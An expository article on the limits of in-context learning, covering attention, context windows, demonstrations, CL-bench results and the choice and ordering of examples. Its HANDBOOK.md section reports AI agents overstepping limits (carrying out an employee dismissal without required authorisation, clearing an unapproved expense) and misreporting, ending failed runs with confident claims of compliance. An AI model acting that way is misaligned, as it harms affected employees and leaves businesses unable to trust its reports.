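# Limits of in-context learning: prompt length, choice of examples and consistency over long tasks

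## What does it mean to give a model knowledge through its prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, and what it learns about language and the world is stored in numbers called weights, which stay fixed once the model is in use. The weights usually do not contain a firm's internal rules, last week's prices or a customer's order history. The most common remedy is to put this information in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. In-context learning is any change in what a model does that comes from material in its prompt, with the weights unchanged. It costs little and takes effect immediately, but it is much less certain that the model will apply the material correctly and keep doing so through a long task.

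### One refund rule, three places to keep it

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for customer-service models, includes a written retail policy for a model that handles a shop's returns. The model must establish who the customer is, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and turn down requests that fall outside the policy. It may send a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a case in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the money on a credit card. The model looks up the customer and all four of the customer's orders, including the line that records the gift-card payment. It then offers to refund the money to the customer's Mastercard, which sounds ordinary but breaks the shop's policy.

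The shop could have put its rule in the prompt. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), τ-bench, the predecessor of these tests, copies the policy word for word into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of buyers and sellers, does the same and adds an instruction to use only the policy text and invent nothing.

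The shop could instead keep the policy in a searchable store and have software find the passages that match each customer's question and paste them into the prompt. This is called retrieval. Anything that applies to prompts in general also applies to retrieved passages, because they are still part of the prompt.

The remaining option is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights so that the rule no longer has to be in the prompt. In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) tried putting the same list of 30 discount rules in the prompt and in the weights. One reason they give for training is that its effects last across sessions.

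### Tokens, the window and the missing memory

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and long words break into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this includes the standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, the results of any lookups and the answer the model is still writing. In 2020 the window of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, held 2,048 tokens. Google lists 1,048,576 for Gemini 4, which is 512 times as many, or roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Anthropic's current models have windows of about the same size, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens,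 of which up to 922,000 can be input. A refund policy of a few pages takes up well under one per cent of a window this size, so space is no longer a problem for a single policy.

A model has no memory between requests. OpenAI calls each request for text "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation every time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt, returns an answer and keeps nothing. A chat feels continuous only because the software around the model resends all the earlier turns with each new one. If each turn of a conversation about a return adds 500 tokens, the model processes 500 tokens at the first turn, 10,000 at the twentieth and 105,000 over all twenty, most of which it has processed before. This is still true when the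 provider stores the conversation. OpenAI offers such storage and still bills all the earlier turns as input.

Text stops influencing the model once it leaves the prompt. Some chat programs drop the oldest messages when the context window fills up. Others use compaction, which replaces older parts of a session with a summary. If the summary omits the sentence about gift cards, the model handles the next request as if it had never been given the rule.

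### How text in the prompt reaches the answer

Most large language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information from one token to another. Multiplying a token's vector by three matrices, all part of the model's weights, yields three new vectors: a query, which stands for what would be relevant to this token; a key, which other tokens' queries can match; and a value, the content on offer. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

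$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a key. In words: multiply a token's query with every key, number by number, and add up the products, which gives one score per key. Divide the scores by √d. Softmax then raises e to each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive shares that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, mixed in those shares.

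The three-token prompt "refund to card" can illustrate how attention works, using invented numbers. Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and let the query of "card" be (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| to | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| card | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

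The output for "card" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Two thirds of the mixture comes from "refund", so the vector for "card" now includes the context of a refund. Real models use much longer vectors and several sets of matrices in parallel, so that different sets can capture different relations between tokens.

Dividing by √d matters because it keeps the scores from growing with d. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the numbers in queries and keys vary independently with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. In their model, where d was 64, typical scores without the division would be around 8 in size. Softmax on such scores gives nearly all the weight to one token, which leaves very small gradients for training. Even in the toy example, leaving out the division raises the weight on "refund" from 0.67 to 0.87.

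When the shop pastes its policy into the prompt, the model's weight matrices don't change. Each token of the policy adds a row to K and a row to V in every layer, and later tokens can draw on these keys and values. Mechanically, this is the only way a prompt supplies knowledge. If the policy is deleted from the prompt, its rows are gone too.

The formula on its own takes no account of order, so shuffling the rows of K and V together doesn't change the output. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a signal for position to each token's vector before the first layer. Order also enters through the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Before the softmax, the mask sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, and since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the later token gets no share. If "to", the second token, has scores of 1, 0 and 3, its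 shares without the mask are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, the last of these for "card". With the mask they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

The mask exists because a model that learns by predicting the next token must not see that token in advance. It also means that the order of a prompt changes what the model computes. If the policy comes before the customer's question, the policy's vectors are the same whatever the question is, and only the tokens from the question onwards can combine information from both. If the question comes first, the policy's vectors can depend on it.

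### Instructions, demonstrations and GPT-3

The shop's policy is an instruction. The shop could also add past requests, each paired with the right decision. These examples are called demonstrations, or shots. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has from a handful to perhaps a hundred. Many-shot prompting uses dozens to thousands, and became practical only when context windows grew.

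*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this approach famous. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. An earlier attempt to specify tasks through the prompt alone had scored 4% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and tested it with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively, and the last score beat the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. Larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations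 than small ones. Some tasks remained hard, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

A solved quiz question does not contain the answer to the next one, so the extra seven points on TriviaQA must come from knowledge already in the weights, which the demonstrations helped the model use. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" without deciding whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. The distinction hardly matters for a quiz, but it does for the shop, because the model cannot work out from its weights alone where this particular firm sends its refunds.

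### Thinking mode and agents

Since GPT-3, models have come to write much of their own prompt. Each token a model produces becomes input for the next, so a model that first writes "paid by gift card, so no refund to a credit card" can use that sentence when it composes its reply. In thinking mode, a model writes extended reasoning before it answers. The idea goes back to prompts whose examples spelled out intermediate steps. In 2022, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, such prompts raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 16% to 47%. Developers now train models to produce the steps unprompted. The reasoning takes up room in the context window. Anthropic keeps reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt for its recent models but removes it for older ones, so a model may not be able to consult its reasons for an earlier decision.

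An agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Van Duijn and colleagues define it as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, carries out the actions and calls the model again. In the tablet case, the model writes a request to look up an order, the harness runs the lookup and pastes the result into the prompt, and the model continues from there. A long task can take hundreds of such rounds. By the end, the policy at the top is a small part of a prompt that consists mostly of lookups, replies and the model's earlier decisions.

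### What would count as stable

Here, stable knowledge injection means supplying knowledge in a way that meets three tests: the model applies the knowledge correctly, does so however the prompt arranges it, and continues to do so for as long as the task lasts. Besides quoting the refund rule, the shop's model must therefore apply it correctly throughout the task.

Uptake is whether the model uses the knowledge in its prompt at all. It can be tested cleanly by comparing the model's results with and without the text, on tasks that need knowledge its weights don't contain. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts around material such as invented legal systems, altered definitions and obscure manuals, along with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.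 Almost all of that success must come from the prompt, but GPT-5.1 still failed about three quarters of the tasks, on inputs that averaged only 10,400 tokens. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the figure doesn't show how well the best current models do. Small models can do far worse, even with a short list of rules. When Asawa and colleagues put their 30 discount rules in the prompt and asked for the price of a shopping cart, Rnj-1, with 8 billion weights, was right 14% of the time and the equally small Llama 3.1 under 5%.

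*Rearranging* the material in a prompt should not change the result. The refund rule should work equally well at the top of the policy, at the bottom, or between the paragraphs on exchanges and cancellations. This is not guaranteed, because of how position and the mask enter the computation. The best-known failure is the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models make the worst use of material from the middle of a prompt.

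*Duration* concerns whether the model still applies the rule at the fortieth step as it did at the first, after other customers' questions, pages of order records and perhaps a summary have come in between. τ-bench scores this strictly, giving an agent zero for the whole conversation if it breaks any one rule, even if the customer got what they asked for.

The shop cannot tell from a zero like that which test its model failed. The model could have offered to refund the Mastercard because it never picked up the rule, because the rule was badly placed in the prompt, or because it stopped applying the rule after the order records added a lot of text. To find out which, the shop would have to ask the question with only the rule in the prompt, then move the rule around within the full policy, and then replay the conversation with shorter lookup results.

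## Can a prompt teach a model something it did not know?

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. Researchers have since described both possibilities in mathematical detail. In task recognition, demonstrations help a model pick out a task its weights can already perform, while in task learning the model infers a new mapping from inputs to outputs. If models could only recognise tasks, no number of demonstrations could teach them the shop's refund rule.

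### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known version of task recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Most documents keep to one subject and style, so a model that learns to predict the next word has to infer these hidden properties from the words so far. The paper bundles them into one variable, θ, called the concept. A prompt full of demonstrations resembles a document with a concept of its own, and the model infers that concept as it would in any other text:

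$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

The formula averages the answers y that the model would give under each possible concept θ, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to p(prompt | θ) × p(θ), which is how well the concept explains the demonstrations times how common it was in training.

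Suppose a model can label a customer's email by topic or by tone, and after training it assigns these tasks probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that each demonstration is four times as probable if the task is tone as it is if the task is topic. The odds on tone start at 1 to 4, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. The two tasks are equally probable after one demonstration, and the probability of tone rises to 0.8 after two and 0.94 after three. The demonstrations only help the model identify which task the user wants, without teaching it anything about tone.

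No number of demonstrations can raise the probability of a concept whose prior probability is zero. Xie and colleagues observed this limit in small models they had trained on artificial text. More demonstrations improved the models' predictions when the prompt used a concept from the training mixture, but in-context learning failed when the concept was new.

### Attention as a learning step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a model could get past that limit. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network: compute the error on some examples, then change the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Take a linear model that predicts y as Wx. If W starts at zero and the step size is η, one step on the squared error (averaged over N examples and halved) gives

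$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^T x)$$

The expression on the right has the form of attention without the softmax. The new input x acts as the query, each example's input as a key and its output as the corresponding value. An attention layer can therefore produce the prediction of a linear model trained on those examples in one pass, without changing its own weights.

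For example, a prompt might show that posting a 1 kg parcel costs $2 and a 2 kg parcel costs $4, then end with a query about a 3 kg parcel. With η set to 0.4 for convenience, gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 dollars per kilogram, so the predicted price is $6. Attention multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get weights of 3 and 6. Applying these weights to the values, 2 and 4, gives 0.2 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 6, the same price.

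Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind on many small regression problems, and its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a new mapping from its prompt. The evidence is weaker for language models, which use softmax and train on ordinary text.

### Random labels and flipped labels

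Researchers have used wrong labels to test whether demonstrations teach a model a task or only identify it. If they only identify it, wrong labels should do little harm as long as the prompt still looks like the right task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt and models of up to 175 billion weights, including GPT-3. Labels picked at random from the correct set lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the labels with random English words did more damage, lowering accuracy by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. The models evidently used the demonstrations to find out which labels were allowed and what the inputs looked like, and relied on training for most of the pairing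 between inputs and labels.

Random labels are a weak test of learning, though. In a two-way choice, half of them are right by chance, and the wrong ones follow no other rule that a model could learn. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, supplied such a rule by flipping every label, so that a glowing film review was labelled "negative". They still scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should fall below 50%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, but large models followed the flipped labels, and the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 dropped from 90% to 22.5%. Large models also did better than small ones when meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the labels, so that training gave no clue to what each word stood for.

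Both accounts therefore describe something real, and which one fits better depends on the model's size and how consistent the demonstrations are. But flipped labels add very little new knowledge. A model that can recognise a positive review needs only one more bit of information to reverse its answers, and a defender of pure recognition can argue that the model had already learned the concept "do the opposite" in training. These models are also several generations old. A harder test would need knowledge that could not have appeared in the training data in any form.

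### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) used it to test whether a model could learn a language from its prompt. The learning materials were a linguist's grammar of more than 500 pages, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The paper scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scores were 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

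*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a grammar book help models translate a language they had never seen. A grammar book explains rules in prose and illustrates them with sentences and their translations. Almost all the improvement in translation came from these parallel sentences, and the explanations on their own added very little. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on parallel sentences did about as well as a large model with the book in its prompt. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

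The models did learn something, since they used Kalamang words from those sentences that were new to them. But Aycock and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that a model had read hundreds of pages of explanation and applied it. That claim is the one that matters for the shop, because a returns policy is nearly all explanation.

### CL-bench

CL-bench, which Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, is a much more direct test of how well models use explanations. Dou and colleagues removed the contexts and found that a model could solve almost none of the tasks from training alone. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work. The prompt contains everything a model needs, so a bad search cannot explain a failure. About half of the tasks come in sequences, in which later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

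| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as an invented country's law | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | New games, programming languages, regulations | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% |
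| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data from which the model must find the law | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% |
| All | | 1,899 | 10,400 | 23.7% |

The ten models, all in thinking mode, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest and DeepSeek V3.2 lowest, at 13.2%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, partly because it often broke constraints explicitly stated in the context. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score slightly, from 21.2% at the low setting to 23.7% at the high one.

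Scores varied widely within categories. On regulations, where a model has to find the relevant provision and apply it, GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks and every model solved more than 29%. On invented mathematical systems, most models solved less than 15%. Legal advice was also much harder than regulations, although both concern the law, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on it. Advice requires a model to weigh evidence and decide which principles matter, whereas regulations are laid out more like a reference manual. The shop's refund policy is closer to the regulations, so models may handle it better than legal advice.

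#### All or nothing

Experts broke each task into an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets every one. In one example, the context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a nonexistent command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the legally required request for airspace, the drone's number and the destination. It met two of the four requirements and scored zero.

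*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a new run of GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting. The model met 76.01% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. If it had an independent 76% chance of meeting each requirement, it would solve a task with the average 16.6 requirements about 1% of the time (0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01). The actual rate is far higher, so the failures must cluster, with many answers entirely right and others wrong in several places.

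Strict scoring explains only part of the models' low scores, though it lowers them more than most readers would guess from the headline. In 281 tasks, a single missed requirement caused the failure. Forgiving one miss per task would raise GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to only about 37%. Strict scoring is also often appropriate. For example, a drone flight without airspace clearance is illegal, however good the rest of the plan is.

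There are two better reasons for caution. One is that GPT-5.1 itself acts as the judge. Dou and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two other models and had people check 100 of them. Agreement was above 90% each time, but a score this low could still be off by a few points. The other reason is that nobody has measured how people do on the benchmark. The experts who wrote the tasks can't serve as neutral subjects, and an outsider might lack the background to follow the material. A score of 23.7% would look less weak if a careful professional, given an afternoon, scored 40% rather than 95%.

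#### What went wrong

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misapplied them in 61.5% and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain several types of error. Outright refusals were rare, at 1.4%.

Ignoring the context accounted for a larger share of failures in the weaker models, up to 66.3% for Doubao 1.6, but misapplying it accounted for between 60% and 66% of failures in all ten models. Better models seem to be better at noticing what is in their prompt, but there is much less evidence that they are better at using it. Shares of failures are an awkward measure of this, though, because the stronger models also failed less often overall.

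### Rules that the question doesn't mention

Zhong and colleagues tried to help the model find the relevant passages with twelve methods of retrieval, reorganisation, self-criticism and checking, but none beat the plain prompt by more than one point. So they went through all the rubrics, 31,592 by their count, and divided them into two kinds. *Content* items concern what an answer states, while *specification* items concern whether it obeys a local rule about form, procedure, checks or required actions. Suppose the context describes a stream of numbered events and a user asks for a log of anomalies. Spotting that a number is missing is content. If the context also requires the log to mark such a gap with an exact warning phrase, using that phrase is specification.

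A language model and a fixed set of rules classified every item separately, and an item got a label only if they agreed. By this method, 55.4% of the items were specification, 22.6% content and 22.0% unclear. Zhong and colleagues could trace 95.5% of the specification items to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Only 0.4% could not be derived, and the remainder came with too little text to judge. The benchmark is therefore largely fair, since models rarely have to guess the graders' private tastes. But a reader could infer just 23.3% of the specification items from the user's question alone. The rest are among the conventions and exceptions in the background material, where a search for passages that resemble the question will tend to miss them.

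In the 281 near misses, the one failed requirement was a specification item 75.3% of the time, mainly because these items make up most of the requirements. The paper's breakdown doesn't suggest that models find these rules harder than facts. GPT-5.1 met about 77% of the specification items for which the paper gives a subtype, against 76% of all items, when weighted by number of items. It met 81.0% of the items about checks and special cases, but only 66.4% of those that demanded an exact phrase and 65.9% of those about completeness.

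Zhong and colleagues then had the model read the context and list every requirement the answer must meet before drafting it. The model used the list to write the draft, then checked the draft against it and fixed what failed. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31% and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. When the researchers shuffled the lists between tasks, scores dropped below those from the plain prompt, so the specific requirements matter and not just the extra rounds of work. Part of the gain could still come from the sample lists in the prompt, which were taken from other tasks and may show the model what sort of thing the rubrics check.

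The lists covered 94.4% of the specification items. With the context available, the model could state nearly all the rules when asked, but it produced a fully correct answer on little more than a quarter of the tasks, so reading comprehension in the ordinary sense can't be the main obstacle.

*From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similar gain from a different procedure, in which models write themselves short guides, or skills, from each context. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%. The method uses a lot of tokens, between 2.4 and 3.1 million per task on a companion benchmark about everyday life, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026).

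### Newer models and training for the skill

The same paper, from October 2026, still lists Zhong and colleagues' 28.1% as the best result on CL-bench. The highest scores with a plain prompt come from *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), for which the AllSpark Team tested several models in September. Hy4-preview, from Tencent, which also made the benchmark, solved 27.6%, Kimi-K3 27.0% and Qwen3.8-2.4T, with 2.4 trillion weights, 23.9%. The comparison included none of the leading closed models, so it is a poor guide to how GPT-6 or the latest Claude would do. Small gaps between papers mean little, since three groups using somewhat different settings measured GPT-5.1 at 21.1%, 22.55% and 23.7%. Still, a gain of about four points is slow progress for a period when many other benchmarks were beaten.

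The AllSpark Team mainly wanted to know whether training could teach a model to use its prompt better. This kind of fine-tuning is unusual because it aims to teach a habit of working from documents, and the facts in them are meant to be useless afterwards. The team collected 3,515 public documents, from court opinions to technical standards, and had a model rewrite them with different names and numbers. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known standard perfectly from memory but scored close to zero after the standard was rewritten. The team then generated questions and had a strong model answer each one twice, once with the document and once without it. The team kept a question for training only if the answer met at least 60% of the question's requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, with a difference of at least 40 points.

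Training on about 9,600 such examples raised the CL-bench score of a model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training, with rewards for each requirement met, raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the score of the far larger Qwen3.8-2.4T, which had written the training answers. The model also improved on other tests of long documents and of following instructions. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, its score fell from 20.9% to 18.7% after the first stage and ended at 20.4%. Because the training questions followed CL-bench's own list of subjects, the gain on that benchmark probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. On CL-bench's companion benchmark about everyday life, the trained model improved from 8.4% to 13.8%, a smaller gain in points but a similar one in proportion.

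A good part of models' weakness at applying rules from a long prompt comes from their training. Pretraining has a model continue a huge number of documents, but rarely requires it to take a rule from page 30 of a document and follow it in a reply to someone who never mentions the rule.

### Following the company handbook

CL-bench tasks require written answers. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, test the same difficulty in office work. Each of their 65 tasks places an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and sometimes a calendar or an online shop, and gives it a short request, such as dealing with today's unread emails. The company handbook determines what the agent may and may not do. The median handbook has 37 pages, or about 14,900 tokens, which is a tiny fraction of a current context window. The longest has 124 pages, and Surge AI, the data company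 behind the benchmark, advertises 100-page handbooks.

Experts wrote ten handbooks based on real policies, and the benchmark's builders changed the details that decide each task, such as who can approve a dismissal or how long a laboratory result stays valid. An agent that works from its memory of a similar policy will get these details wrong. The agent must also find and open the handbook, so the rules enter its prompt through a lookup rather than its standing instructions. An average run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls.

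Ordinary code, rather than a model, does the grading. It checks the state of the company afterwards against 824 criteria, 28.2% of which concern things that must not have happened. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three people in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The calendar must end up with exactly 286 events, and the mailbox must contain the same seven messages as before.

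Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 21.9% of its runs. Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2% in July. By late November, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 52.3%, then Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and as with CL-bench, near misses are common. If runs that missed only one criterion had counted as passes, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 46%. Panavas and colleagues argue that the missed criterion is often the most important one, such as an approval or a reason to stop.

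Their examples support this. One handbook allows staff to begin a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people. A vice-president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee at once. In all three runs that Surge AI describes, GPT-5.5 carried out the whole procedure, having the employee's access revoked, requesting the final pay and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one run it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead.

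Claude Opus 4.8 failed in a subtler way. A finance handbook required a manager's approval for any item above $5,000, but a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. The model looked up the approver's account and reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then wrongly concluded that the account belonged to the finance controller and cleared the expense. More reasoning does not reliably prevent such errors. At higher reasoning settings, Opus 4.8 gained 3.0 points overall, GPT-5.5 gained nothing and GLM 5.2 lost 2.7.

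In a third case, a pharmacy's handbook required staff to stop if a patient's laboratory result was more than six months old. The result was one day past the limit, and its date was in the file name, but Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file. It sent the request to the insurer and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly all the failed runs that Panavas and colleagues read ended with a similarly confident report, often citing the sections that the agent had violated. A business that relied on its agent's summaries would not know about these failures.

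Panavas and colleagues think that a handbook acts on current models like one more retrieved document, whose influence fades as a task goes on and other messages compete with it. The failed runs fit this description, since the agents usually found the handbook and quoted from it. But the explanation is based on reading transcripts. The benchmark has no version of the dismissal task with a one-page handbook, or with the vice-president's email at the first step instead of a later one, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model would have obeyed the vice-president even if the handbook's influence hadn't faded.

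## Which examples should a prompt contain, and in what order?

The shop has years of past requests that could serve as demonstrations, and the Kalamang experiments suggest that examples can help a model more than explanations do. Only some of the requests fit in a short prompt, and early experiments with GPT-3 showed that the choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew five random sets of demonstrations for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative. GPT-3's accuracy was 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%, so the worst set led to about three times as many mistakes as the best.

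Order can matter even more. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) took ten sets of four SST-2 demonstrations and ran the 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on all 24 orders of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Results still varied widely with 16 demonstrations. The causal mask makes order matter more in a prompt than in ordinary training, where it is a minor detail.

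### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. When the researchers gave the model four factual questions with their answers, 50.2% of its answers to new questions repeated one of those four, although one of the four was correct for only 24.7% of the new questions. Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. If the shop's last two examples were refusals, a model with this bias would probably turn down too many refunds. Common-token bias favours words that are frequent in the training data. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

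These biases mostly shift the model's probabilities in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues could measure and remove the shift. They kept the demonstrations, replaced the new input with a content-free one such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. With two labels, an unbiased model would give each 50%. They then divided each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the content-free input and chose the label with the largest result.

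In their example, the prompt contains one negative review ("Subpar acting") and one positive ("Beautiful film"). The model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, which leaves 38.2% for negative. Suppose it then rates a real review as 55% positive and 45% negative:

$$\frac{0.55}{0.618} \approx 0.89 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.45}{0.382} \approx 1.18$$

The corrected answer is "negative". A review rated 70% positive would stay positive, with a score of 1.13 for positive and 0.79 for negative. With two labels, the procedure only raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

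This correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The bias depends on the demonstrations, so it has to be measured again for each new set. The correction also can't fix a prompt that leads the model to score bad reviews higher than good ones, because shifting the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

### Good orders do not carry over

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that calibration raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. They tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations on models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights and found no pattern common to the good orders. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rankings of the 24 orders on two sizes of GPT-3 were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Larger models reduced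 the differences between orders on only some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

Most of the bad orders made a model give one label far too often, and Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without labelled test data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the demonstrations and then classify them under each order. They preferred the orders with the most evenly spread predictions, measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of predictions that each label receives. They would therefore choose an order that splits predictions 50–50 (entropy 0.69) over one that splits them 90–10 (entropy 0.33). Across eleven tasks, accuracy rose by a relative 13%. On SST-2, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%.

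The method assumes that the labels should be about equally common. If the shop rightly accepts nine refund requests in ten, an even split between accepting and refusing suggests a bad prompt. *Order Matters* (2025) again found in experiments that it is hard to identify orders that work well everywhere.

### Examples that resemble the question

The shop could choose new demonstrations for every request instead of using one fixed set. Liu and colleagues did this with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The shop would encode all its past requests once. It would then encode each new request, find the few past requests with the nearest vectors, and paste them into the prompt with their decisions.

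On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. On longer film reviews, its accuracy was 92.0% with three near examples, against an average of 88.0% with random ones. Which examples count as near depends on the encoder. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell to 90.4%, while fine-tuning it on sentiment raised accuracy to 93.4%. Little of that last gain comes from in-context learning, however, since a majority vote among the labels retrieved by the sentiment encoder, without GPT-3, already scored 92.5%.

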